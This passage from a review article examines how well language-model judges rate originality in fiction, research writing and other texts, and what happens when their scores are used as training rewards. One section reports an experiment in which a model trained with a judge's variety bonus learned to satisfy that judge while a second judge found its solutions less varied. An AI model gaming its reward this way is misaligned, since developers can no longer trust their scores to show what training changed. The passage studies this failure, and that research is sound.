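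With only ten prompts, the study could have missed a modest change. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate that later training could have increased a judge's preference for predictable stories by up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on pairs with much larger differences. These bounds don't rule out a preference that a judge already had as a base model, and OLMo-2's base judge was the only one that clearly preferred predictable stories on this question.

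The pairs are also flawed because each one compares stories from different training stages. A judge that seems to prefer predictable writing may just prefer writing from later stages. When the researchers adjusted for stage, some of the slopes changed sign, so they draw no conclusion about whether the judges prefer predictable or unpredictable writing.

### When unpredictable stories are worse

To fix this, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get one model to write pairs of equally good stories that differed in predictability. Asking Zephyr for a story it would write less than 10% of the time produced stories that were no less predictable, perhaps because the model turned to stock melodrama such as apocalypses. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made stories much less predictable, by 0.77 nats, but also less coherent. In one story, a river appears on a map, hasn't existed for centuries, and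 then turns out to have been erased from the map. Choosing the least predictable of several ordinary stories produced a smaller gap in predictability and some similar failures.

The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six pairs and also found it more creative in six. The sample is tiny and includes some deliberately extreme pairs, but it shows why a correlation between low perplexity and high scores is weak evidence of bias. A judge may be giving a less predictable story a low score because it makes no sense. The stories failed the minimum standard of coherence the researchers had set, so no judge rated these pairs.

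### Asking which story is "more creative"

Before interpreting a judge's preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that the judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. They paired six stories from each of the ten prompts with shuffled copies. To pass, a judge had to prefer the intact story in at least 80% of the 60 pairs.

Every judge passed when asked which story was "better". When asked which was "more creative", both base models passed and all five trained models failed, as the last column of the table shows. The question's format doesn't explain the failures, because changing it made little difference to the two SFT judges that the researchers retested. Those two judges also passed the "better" question after the researchers corrected a grammatical error in it.

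The models failed in different ways. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treats "creative" as "unusual", whether or not the text is good. That would be a mistake in judging creativity, which also requires value, but less clearly a mistake in judging originality alone. The other four trained models mostly chose whichever text came first, so their choices don't show how they judge creativity.

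Preferring scrambled text is the opposite of preferring predictable text. But the check doesn't show that these judges are useless on real stories, where their choices varied and were more consistent across the two orders. Passing the check doesn't prove much either, since even on the "better" question the judges identified a story written for the wrong prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. All seven models are small, and a large modern judge might have no trouble with either question.

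### Human literature reviews ranked below machine-written ones

A preference for machine-written text also appears outside fiction. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare literature reviews on topics they knew. The participants made about 3,000 comparisons between pairs of drafts, without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers used these results to calculate Elo ratings, which rise with each win, for human drafts and nine AI systems. They then calculated a second set of ratings from the verdicts of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model.

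| Draft and criterion | Experts' rating (rank of 10) | Qwen3-235B's rating (rank of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, overall usefulness | 1,669 (1st) | 310 (8th) |
| GPT-5.2, overall usefulness | 1,449 (2nd) | 2,490 (1st) |
| Human, research suggestions | 1,522 (1st) | 407 (8th) |
| GPT-5.2, research suggestions | 1,273 (3rd) | 2,367 (1st) |

Research suggestions are the criterion closest to originality, because the question was which draft identified important gaps that weren't obvious. Experts ranked the human drafts first on this too.

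When judging literature reviews for overall usefulness, Qwen3-235B ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did, with only two pairs of neighbors swapped. Its main error was in where it placed the human drafts. It agreed with another model judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 75% of these verdicts, but with the experts on only 61%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that model judges share a taste for fluent, polished text. They did not measure perplexity, so the drafts' formatting or some other feature of machine writing could equally be responsible.

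The problem varies by judge. With the same simple prompt, the judge's overall ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.47 for Qwen3-235B, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would be hard for a judge to reach 0.77 or 0.81 while making an equally severe error about the human drafts.

### How much of a low originality score predictability explains

Nik Khah and Bahreini's "more creative" question comes closest to a direct estimate of judges' preference for predictable text. On an average pair, OLMo-2's final judge leaned toward the more predictable story by about 2 percentage points, while Zephyr's DPO judge leaned toward the less predictable one by about 4. Both effects are small, and both judges failed the scrambled-text check on the same question. These results give little reason to think that a preference for predictability alone could push an original story far down a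 ranking.

Larger judges may respond more strongly, and the results for quality judgments make it plausible that originality scores are affected too. But even where quality judgments are strongly associated with predictability, something else could be the cause. The evidence that some judges undervalue human writing is stronger than the evidence about why they do.

A better test would vary ideas and wording independently. It would present each idea, common or rare, once in plain prose and once in unusual prose, and human readers would confirm that every version made sense. If unusual prose lowered a judge's originality scores but not people's, the judge would be penalizing unpredictable wording.

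## How closely judges match human opinion of creative writing

If model judges undervalue human writing, they should struggle to recognize good fiction by professional authors. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on this in *Art or Artifice?*. They asked eight people with a background in creative writing how they would measure creativity in a short story, and condensed the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests. Three concern originality: whether an average reader would get an original idea from the story, whether it avoids clichés, and whether its form is original. The rest cover matters such as pacing, endings and character development.

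Ten other experts applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The models expanded their drafts to within 200 words of the originals' length, so the professionals had little advantage in plot or length. On average, the *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 8.7% for GPT-3.5's, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 30.0% for Claude's.

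The same three models then applied the tests as judges. The table shows their agreement with the experts' majority verdicts, measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Tests | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three originality tests | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.41 |

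This is a very poor result, because the contrast between the *New Yorker* stories and the others was so large that a rule passing every *New Yorker* story and failing the rest would have agreed with the experts most of the time. Some of the judges may have barely distinguished between stories. Five of GPT-4's 14 kappas were zero, which is what a judge gets if it gives every story the same answer.

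The judges did poorly overall but best on originality, and the highest kappa was GPT-4's 0.31 for avoiding clichés. All three models are long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current judges.

### Predicting which story readers will like

Later benchmarks contain far more texts, but their labels record only which of two texts people preferred. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to a prompt and upvote the ones they like. Early stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers used only pairs in which the more popular story appeared later. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the two totals had to differ by at least 25%. The more popular story was longer in 65% of the pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until neither longer nor shorter stories had an advantage.

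That left 2,480 pairs for testing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the untrained judges, choosing the more popular story 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71%, GPT-4.1 70%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B only 58%.

Fein and colleagues also trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs. One common type gives each story a score, r, and learns scores that fit the votes under this formula:

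P(readers prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A story that scores one point higher than its rival has a 73% chance of being preferred. The best reward models were small but reached 78%, outperforming Claude.

Part of this lead may come from learning what Reddit users like, but the untrained judges also had some help with that. The researchers wrote several prompts and chose the one that worked best for each family of models. Half of the prompts asked the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes, and half listed originality as one of several criteria.

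The reward model's advantage shrank on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories for 40 of the prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the story it picked as best 57% of the time and the one it picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

### Preferences among machine-written texts

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built the benchmark WritingPreferenceBench entirely from machine-written texts. Twenty models responded to requests in 51 genres, from poems to product manuals. An automated filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the request.

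Trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the text was creative and good enough to publish, a 2 meant it was competent but predictable, and a 1 meant it was formulaic. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point. The benchmark contains 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

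Fourteen untrained judges preferred the text that annotators had scored higher in 53.9% of pairs on average, and seven reward models did so in 58.2%. Ying and colleagues describe the judges' average as indistinguishable from chance, but individual judges differed widely. With 1,200 pairs, a judge that guesses should score within about three points of 50%. On the English pairs, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, both far above that range. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the Chinese pairs, which is too low to be guessing and means it tended to prefer the texts that annotators had scored lower.

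The best reward model reached 81.8% accuracy in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It writes out its reasoning before choosing, and Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require this. The evidence for this is weak, because two other reward models that reason first scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and one that doesn't scored 62.6%. In LitBench, training a reward model to reason first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

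Length may have helped some models match human preferences. Ying and colleagues rejected pairs with large differences in length, yet the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840. A few very long texts account for part of this gap, but the medians also differ, at about 962 and 792 words.

The researchers also stress how much accuracy varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% on English poetry and 35% on English scripts. But these groups are small. The English poetry scores differ by multiples of four percentage points, which implies about 25 pairs, and the lowest score for any reward model, 18.2% on Chinese poetry, is probably two correct choices out of 11. Even so, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the scripts, so they seem to have shared a preference that the annotators didn't.

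### Why the two benchmarks give such different results

Comparing LitBench's 73% with WritingPreferenceBench's 53.9% exaggerates the difference, because the first figure is for the best judge and the second is an average. The best untrained judges scored 73% on LitBench and 69% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench. The averages were about 67% and 55%.

The inclusion of product manuals and other practical writing doesn't explain the rest. On English fiction alone, the 14 judges averaged only 53%. (They averaged 66% on Chinese fiction, for which a different team of annotators provided the labels.)

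A more likely explanation is that Reddit stories come from people with very different levels of skill, while the texts in WritingPreferenceBench come from models that all write competently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73% on Reddit stories to chance on GPT-written ones, which fits this explanation, although different readers labeled the two sets.

Ying and colleagues argue that models mainly learn to spot errors, so they fail once a filter has removed the errors. This argument can't fully explain the LitBench results. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the LitBench story pairs and found that the losing stories were often dry or confusing but generally free of bad grammar and incoherence. Many winners had an unexpected twist or a good joke.

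The labels also differ. Every LitBench story had at least 10 upvotes, while only four annotators scored the English texts in WritingPreferenceBench, so their individual tastes affect the labels more. Fein and colleagues also tuned their prompts, while Ying and colleagues gave every judge the same one. Because the benchmarks differ in all these ways at once, their results can't show how much each difference matters.

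### Preferred does not mean more original

Neither benchmark tests whether a judge can rate originality. An upvote shows that a reader liked a story, which may be because it was original, funny, moving or about a favorite subject. The annotators' scale in WritingPreferenceBench comes closer to measuring originality, since only a text with some originality should get a 3. But the score also depends on style and structure, so it can't isolate originality.

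Suppose readers prefer the more original story in 60% of pairs. A judge that always picked the more original story would score only 60% on the benchmark. Another judge could score 73% by recognizing humor and clear prose, without being able to recognize originality. A developer who chose between them on benchmark accuracy would pick the wrong one for rating originality.

A judge with a high score is still useful to a developer who wants to predict what readers will enjoy. The score is also some evidence that judges don't respond only to length, since Fein and colleagues balanced their pairs for length.

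### Rating plots, papers and solutions

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing originality itself. They collected 150 film plots by people and 150 stories by language models, and labeled the human ones creative and the others uncreative. To check these labels, they asked 18 annotators to compare 100 pairs on how predictable each plot was and how original its events were. The annotators chose the human plot in 88 pairs.

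Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated each plot from 1 to 5 on several criteria. Lu and colleagues counted a plot as creative if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 150 human plots and none of the machine-written ones met this standard, so overall accuracy was 51%.

The cut-off caused much of this failure. Claude's ratings averaged 2.69 for the human plots and 2.02 for the machine-written ones, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.55. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen machine-written one about 76% of the time. Claude could therefore rank the plots moderately well, but it gave too few 4s for a cut-off of 4 to work. The judge in Tutone and colleagues' study had the opposite problem, giving nearly every story a 5.

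Claude's preference for the human plots also shows that judges don't always favor machine-written text. But the result doesn't prove that Claude was responding to originality, because the researchers took additional human plots from film-summary websites, which may have a recognizable style.

Judges did worse on research papers. Lu and colleagues chose 513 accepted and 513 rejected submissions to a machine-learning conference, balancing the two groups on their scores for soundness and presentation. The judge's scores for contribution, the closest criterion to originality, correlated with the reviewers' scores at only 0.159. The best result from any model was 0.234. But the judges saw only the introductions, while the reviewers had the whole papers.

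The wording of the question also mattered. For solutions to practical problems using everyday objects, the researchers asked whether each solution was "conventional" and, separately, whether it was "unconventional". The answers contradicted each other for about 20% of the solutions. Some of these contradictions may be random, because Claude was inconsistent even when the wording stayed the same. When it judged 20 cases three times each, it gave the same verdict all three times in only 40% of them, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. More than half of those consistent verdicts were wrong.

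### Judges that agree with each other

*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese writing in 12 genres, reports much higher agreement. Its method scores a text's content, format and overall impression separately, then combines the scores with weights chosen for each task. The results had a correlation of 0.93 with experts' ratings.

This figure is for ranking nine language models by their average scores, which is much easier than judging individual texts. Suppose a judge knows how good each model is on average but can't tell a model's better texts from its worse ones. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and scores for individual texts vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1 point, the judge's scores would correlate with human scores at only 0.08. Averaging over 221 texts per model, the number in the main human evaluation,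 would cancel most of that variation and raise the correlation to 0.95. Even a simple count of words shared with a reference text reached 0.75 in Feng and colleagues' test. But the judges of advertising ideas that Bhat and colleagues tested averaged only about 0.35 when ranking models.

Feng and colleagues also compared five judges' scores on individual texts. The judges' scores all correlated with each other at more than 0.5, but those from GLM-4 and GPT-4o correlated very poorly with the experts' scores. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.67, so disagreement among the experts can't account for the weakest judges' results.

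A developer can't treat agreement among several judges as independent confirmation that they are right. If all of them favor the same style, adding judges makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate. Zhao and colleagues also found that, on literature reviews, one judge agreed with another more often than with experts. HoWToBench has no separate criterion for originality, so it doesn't show whether judges share mistakes about originality.

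### How much people agree

Human disagreement limits how closely any judge can match human opinion. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, different experts' counts of how many tests a story passed correlated at 0.69. If the experts disagreed only because of random error, even a perfect judge would correlate with a single expert at only √0.69, or about 0.83.

Experts can agree fairly well on originality. Their kappa for whether a story offered an original idea was 0.66, tied for the highest of the 14 tests, compared with 0.27 for whether it was coherent. The sharp contrast between professional and machine-written stories probably made agreement easier, and experts might disagree more about the originality of stories closer in quality.

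A similar limit applies when readers choose between two texts. If two readers agree on a fraction *a* of their choices, the highest expected agreement between any judge and a single reader is:

ceiling = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

If readers agree 80% of the time, the ceiling is about 89%. If they agree only 58% of the time, it is 70%.

In the second case, *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and five experts compare 10 pairs of machine-written research reports by the same criteria. Two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, while GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, close to the maximum possible given the experts' disagreements. It also matched the majority on eight of the 10 pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the 68% is 54% to 80%, but the result shows why an accuracy in the 60s isn't necessarily poor.

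How well a judge matches human opinion also depends on whose opinion is used. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowd workers, unlike English teachers, had trouble telling machine-written stories from human ones. In a comparison of five-sentence stories by people and by 60 language models, lay readers and model judges both rated the machine-written stories as more creative. But experts' ratings generally agreed with automated measures, on which those stories scored lower for novelty and surprise than the average person's.

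A judge can match popular opinion while disagreeing with experts. LitBench's Reddit voters and crowd workers mostly represent popular opinion, and its best reward model was trained only on Reddit votes. A developer looking for work that experts would find original needs labels from experts.

### Have newer judges improved?

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 and two human annotators compared pairs of research proposals and chose the more original one in each. GPT-5.1 agreed with the annotators on 43 of 60 choices, or about 72%. That is clearly better than chance, but the sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 59% to 82%.

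Each comparison in that test paired a model's proposal with a reference proposal. If the annotators usually preferred one of the two sources, a judge could score well just by favoring that source. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 can pick the more original of two proposals from the same source.

The 2026 results are weaker for literary writing. Modarres and colleagues tested judges on short Persian texts and found only modest agreement with people, even though the judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tutone and colleagues used an older model, which agreed only weakly with readers about stories.

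Stronger models have been tested more broadly, but not necessarily on taste. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of its test sets includes creative writing, but the labels record which answer is objectively correct, not which one readers prefer or find more original.

These tests use different texts, questions and raters from the earlier ones, so they can't show how much judges have improved. For example, GPT-5.1's 72% on research proposals measures agreement about originality, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73% on Reddit stories measures agreement about popularity. Running current judges on the LitBench pairs would show whether they predict readers' preferences better than earlier judges did. Testing whether they also recognize originality better would require people to say which story in each pair is more original.

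## What happens to originality when judge scores are used for training

A model trained on a judge's scores can't ignore the ones that look wrong, as a human reader can, so it will write more of whatever scores highly. If the originality score mostly reflects quality or length, training may raise it by making answers longer and more polished but no more original.

### From sampled responses to a trained model

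AI-feedback pipelines differ in detail, but most follow the same steps:

1. **Sample.** One or more models write several responses to each prompt.
2. **Score.** A model judge rates each response on one or more criteria.
3. **Combine.** The developer merges the ratings into one number per response.
4. **Compare.** The developer uses these numbers as rewards, or turns them into preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response.
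5. **Train.** The model learns to earn higher rewards, or to make the chosen responses more likely than the rejected ones.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, described an early large pipeline of this kind in full. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each one. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether it admits uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness. It scored each criterion in a separate call with its own prompt, but saw all four responses together, which Cui and colleagues hoped would keep its standards consistent.

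They averaged the four ratings and used the averages to form 340,025 preference pairs. With these and three sets of human preferences, they trained a reward model to minimize:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term m grows with the gap between GPT-4's ratings, so the reward model learns to score two responses further apart when GPT-4 rated them further apart. In the last step, a 13-billion-parameter chat model learned to produce responses that the reward model scored higher.

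Training made the chat model a better general assistant, at least by GPT-4's ratings. Its average win rate against older OpenAI models rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. People also judged 266 comparisons and gave the trained model a win rate of 64.3%, close to the 67.3% GPT-4 gave it on the same set.

Originality is not one of the four criteria, so this pipeline leaves it out at the scoring step. An unusual answer scores higher only if GPT-4 also rates it as, for example, more helpful or more truthful. That is reasonable for many of the prompts, some of which came from a test of common misconceptions, where an original answer is usually wrong. It is less reasonable when the prompt asks for a story or a list of new ideas.

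### How averaging can cancel an originality score

Suppose a developer adds originality to these criteria and gives all five equal weight. A conventional answer gets 5 on each of the four old criteria and 1 for originality. An original answer gets 4 on each of the old criteria and 5 for originality. Both average 4.2, so the original answer's four-point lead on originality only makes up for losing one point on each of the other criteria. If there is a halo effect, one slightly unfavorable impression may have caused all four of those lost points.

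A small weight on originality isn't necessarily a mistake, because a developer may care more about accuracy than about new ideas. But if every response gets the same originality score, the score has no effect at any weight, because it cancels out when the pipeline compares responses. The judge that Tutone and colleagues tested gave all 100 machine-written stories a 5 for originality. The responses in an AI-feedback pipeline are usually machine-written too, so a ceiling effect on machine-written text is most harmful in training.

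Some later pipelines reward creativity or variety, and the experiments below test several of them. These are research projects, so they don't show how often developers of widely used models reward originality.

### Half the weight, almost none of the reward

An originality score can vary from one response to the next and still carry little information about originality. Suppose a developer sets the reward to half the quality score, Q, and half the originality score, O:

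reward = 0.5 Q + 0.5 O

Suppose also that the judge rates quality correctly, but that its originality score is mostly made up of other things:

O = 0.7 quality + 0.4 length + 0.1 true novelty

Substituting this into the reward gives:

reward = 0.85 quality + 0.20 length + 0.05 true novelty

The developer meant to put half the weight on originality, but one extra point of length is now worth as much as four extra points of novelty. These coefficients are made up, and no study has measured them for a real judge. The table applies them to four answers to the brick task, with quality, length and novelty each on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column shows the reward if the originality score equaled true novelty.

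| Answer | Quality | Length | True novelty | Originality score | Reward | Reward with true novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a garden wall, with full instructions | 9 | 8 | 1 | 9.6 | 9.30 | 5.0 |
| Grind it into pigment for a mural, in one line | 8 | 2 | 9 | 7.3 | 7.65 | 8.5 |
| Use it as a doorstop, in one line | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6.6 | 7.30 | 5.0 |
| Eat it for breakfast, in one line | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 5.5 |

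The pipeline picks the garden wall answer, although a reward based on true novelty would favor the pigment answer. If the developer makes a preference pair from the two, the pigment answer becomes the rejected response, and training on the pair teaches the model to avoid the more original idea.

The wall wins because of its length, not its slightly higher quality. If both answers had a quality of 8, the wall would still win by 8.45 to 7.65. Novelty can only settle near-ties, as when the pigment beats the doorstop, which has the same quality and length.

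A developer who notices the dull answers might give originality more weight, which would make things worse. The wall's lead over the pigment grows from 1.65 to 2.3 points when all the weight is on the originality score, and shrinks to 1 point when it is all on quality.

How far this applies depends on the judge and the task. When the responses are very short uses for an object, length hardly varies, so true novelty would probably have a much larger coefficient. For stories, the made-up formula may be more accurate.

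### A judge's reward for creative greetings

Training on a judge's verdicts can still produce writing that people find more creative. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as New Year or buying a car. A model judge gave each greeting a reward of 1 if it was good and 0 if it was bad. To refine the judge's prompt, the researchers had another model write subtly bad greetings for the judge to detect. They also used labeled examples to correct the judge.

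The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Trained evaluators, who worked separately from the research team, then rated greetings from 1 to 3 on five criteria:

| Version of the model | Language | Creativity | Emotion | Cultural fit | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.05 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
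| Fine-tuned on example greetings | 2.31 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Trained with the judge's reward | 2.51 | 2.65 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.61 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained with the judge's reward | 2.34 | 2.35 | 2.45 | 2.48 | 2.36 |

With the judge's reward alone, creativity rose by 0.69 points, more than any other criterion. The creativity ratings came from people rather than from the judge that supplied the reward, so this is good evidence that a judge's reward doesn't have to make writing less creative.

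This result is weaker evidence that the judge recognized creativity in particular. All five ratings rose, by 0.46 to 0.69 points, so people may have rated creativity higher partly because the greetings were better overall. When the model had already learned from example greetings, the judge's reward left creativity almost unchanged, at 2.35 compared with 2.37.

A pass-or-fail reward also gives the model no incentive to make a greeting more original once it passes. The evaluators' rubric has the same limitation when Wei and colleagues turn it into a pass rate. A greeting passes if its weighted average is at least 2, and creativity counts for 30% of that average. A greeting with the lowest creativity score can therefore pass with an average of 2.15 if it scores 3 for language and emotion and 2 for cultural fit and content.

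The evaluators rated greetings one at a time, so the ratings don't show whether the model's greetings became more alike. A model that always used the same striking metaphor could score well. Wei and colleagues do report that the model's choice of each token became less certain during training, which suggests that it didn't settle on one fixed wording. This doesn't show whether its ideas became more varied.

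### Giving novelty its own signal

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, kept novelty and quality apart in training. They started with people's creativity ratings of responses to tests such as the Alternate Uses Task, and turned them into 42,058 preference pairs. They then trained two small open models on these pairs with a modified version of DPO:

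loss = −w × log σ( β × [ change(chosen) − change(rejected) ] )

w = λ₁ diversity + λ₂ novelty + λ₃ surprise + λ₄ quality

"Change" is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response has become since the start of this training stage, and β is a constant. The four scores in w describe the chosen response, and the developer sets their weights, λ₁ to λ₄. A separate reward model supplies the quality score, and formulas based on word meanings and perplexity supply the other three, so no model judge rates originality.

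The weight w makes some pairs count more than others. It can't reverse a pair, because people's ratings already determine which response is better. Adding quality to w can still cancel the emphasis on novelty. Suppose the chosen response in one pair scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.2 for quality, and the chosen response in another scores 0.2 for novelty and 0.9 for quality. If w is the novelty score alone, the first pair counts 4.5 times as much as the second, but if w is the sum of the two scores, both pairs get a weight of 1.1.

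The results fit this account. Training with the novelty, diversity or surprise score produced the best result on that score. Adding the quality score to the training raised quality but lowered the score the researchers were trying to improve.

Ismayilzada and colleagues used the same formulas for training and testing, so these results alone don't show that the models became more original. They also ran two independent checks. In 320 blind comparisons, people told to ignore length chose the more creative of two responses. The version trained on novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four comparison models, including GPT-4o, and the version also trained on quality did slightly worse. The trained models also scored highly for novelty on NoveltyBench, an outside benchmark.

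The human test was small, with 15 recruited participants and four prompts from a single task, sentence completion. The researchers asked participants about overall creativity and showed them only each model's best responses, selected using the researchers' automatic scores.

Ordinary DPO on the same pairs, with no extra scores, beat existing models such as GPT-4o on the automatic measures. This suggests that training on preferences doesn't have to make writing conventional if the people who supply the preferences are rating creativity. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) found that standard methods often raised the reward but reduced the variety of a model's responses, whereas a method with a separate diversity criterion raised both.

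### When a model learns to satisfy its judge

A separate originality score helps only if it keeps measuring originality during training. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to reward variety directly and checked the result with a second judge that was not used in training. The task was mathematics, where two correct solutions can differ in approach or only in wording.

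Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, wrote several solutions to each problem, and the judge grouped the correct ones by approach. In one version of the reward, each correct solution earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the size of its group. If four of five correct solutions used algebra and one used geometry, the geometric solution would earn a bonus of 1 and the others 0.5 each.

The second judge was GPT-5.2. On 80 pairs of solutions, it agreed with human labels about whether the approach was the same 85% of the time. The table shows how many different approaches each judge found, on average, in 16 correct solutions to a problem:

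| Training | Judge that supplied the reward | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Correct answers only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Correct answers plus variety bonus (three versions) | 1.66–1.79 | 1.43–1.50 |

Measured by the judge that supplied the reward, solutions were about as varied with the bonus as after training for correct answers alone. Measured by a second judge, the bonus made them less varied. With the 1/√n bonus, variety fell 18% from its starting level by the first judge's count and 38% by the second's. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write solutions that one judge would count as different. Their conclusions held when they replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 5.

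The experiment used one size of model and measured variety across a set of correct solutions, not the originality of a single story. Still, the same thing could happen to an originality score. A judge may agree well with people on ordinary text but stop agreeing with them once a model has trained against it, and nobody could detect this from the judge's scores alone.

### Does merging the scores make writing more uniform?

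None of these experiments tests separately whether merging originality with quality makes writing more uniform, and no other published study appears to have done so. Ismayilzada and colleagues came closest by training otherwise similar models with and without a quality signal. But their novelty scores were already separate from quality, so the comparison shows the effect of adding quality to a distinct novelty signal, not the effect of using a judge's originality score that already repeats quality.

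Some judges' originality scores are hard to separate from other scores, and adding a quality signal can weaken training for novelty. A model can also learn to get higher scores from a judge without producing more varied text. The broader claim that a merged reward causes much of the sameness in machine-written text is an inference from these findings and from the algebra.

### Human preferences for typical text

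The sameness could also come from people. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes that human raters prefer familiar text, a tendency it calls typicality bias, and that models learn it from preference data. It describes the reward as:

reward = true usefulness + α × log p(response) + noise

Here p is the probability that a base model assigns to the response, used as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is above zero, people rate more typical text higher even when it is no more useful.

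To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, so correctness could not explain a difference in their helpfulness ratings. On average, people rated the more predictable response as more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another.

The result is statistically clear, but some of the bias that α measures may be a legitimate preference for better writing rather than a preference for familiar text. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or coherence, and the clearer answer is often easier to predict.

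The paper then derives what such a bias does in training. In the standard method, a penalty with strength β keeps the trained model close to the base model. When several responses are equally useful, the best possible trained model gives each one a probability proportional to:

p(response)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model has three jokes about coffee that raters find equally useful, and it tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, then γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%, so the model now tells the most typical joke 78% of the time instead of 50%.

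This can happen without a model judge and without any confusion between originality and quality. It would happen even if a reward model predicted human preferences perfectly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also makes this point. But typicality bias doesn't rule out an effect of merged scores. A judge trained on human preferences may bring the same bias into both its quality and its originality scores.

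Writing can also become more uniform before preference training begins. In both model families that Nik Khah and Bahreini studied, unpredictability had already dropped after supervised fine-tuning. Other research reviewed in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) finds that fine-tuning preserves variety and that DPO reduces it. The stage at which variety drops seems to differ between model families. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also notes that some models are more varied than the data they should match.

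Language models often write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this habit in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The model could have copied the habit from those stories, so a judge's scoring error isn't needed to explain it.

### The risk of a feedback loop

Tutone and colleagues warn that using language models to prepare training data, score the results and train new models could create a "closed, self-reinforcing feedback loop". Judges would give higher scores to predictable writing, new models would produce more of it, and those models would then be used as judges. The researchers didn't train a model, so the loop is a prediction based on how one judge scored 200 stories.

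In one version of the loop, each new judge would favor predictable writing more than the last. Nik Khah and Bahreini's results are evidence against this for small models, whose preferences as judges hardly changed with training.

But a loop can narrow a model's writing even if the judge's preferences stay the same. After the first round of training in the coffee example, the model told its most typical joke 78% of the time. If the developer starts again from that model and applies the same bias, the share rises to 92%. This assumes that the jokes remain equally good by the judge's standards and that the developer adds no new human writing or preferences between rounds. None of the experiments described here tested such a second round.

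## Ways of scoring originality apart from quality

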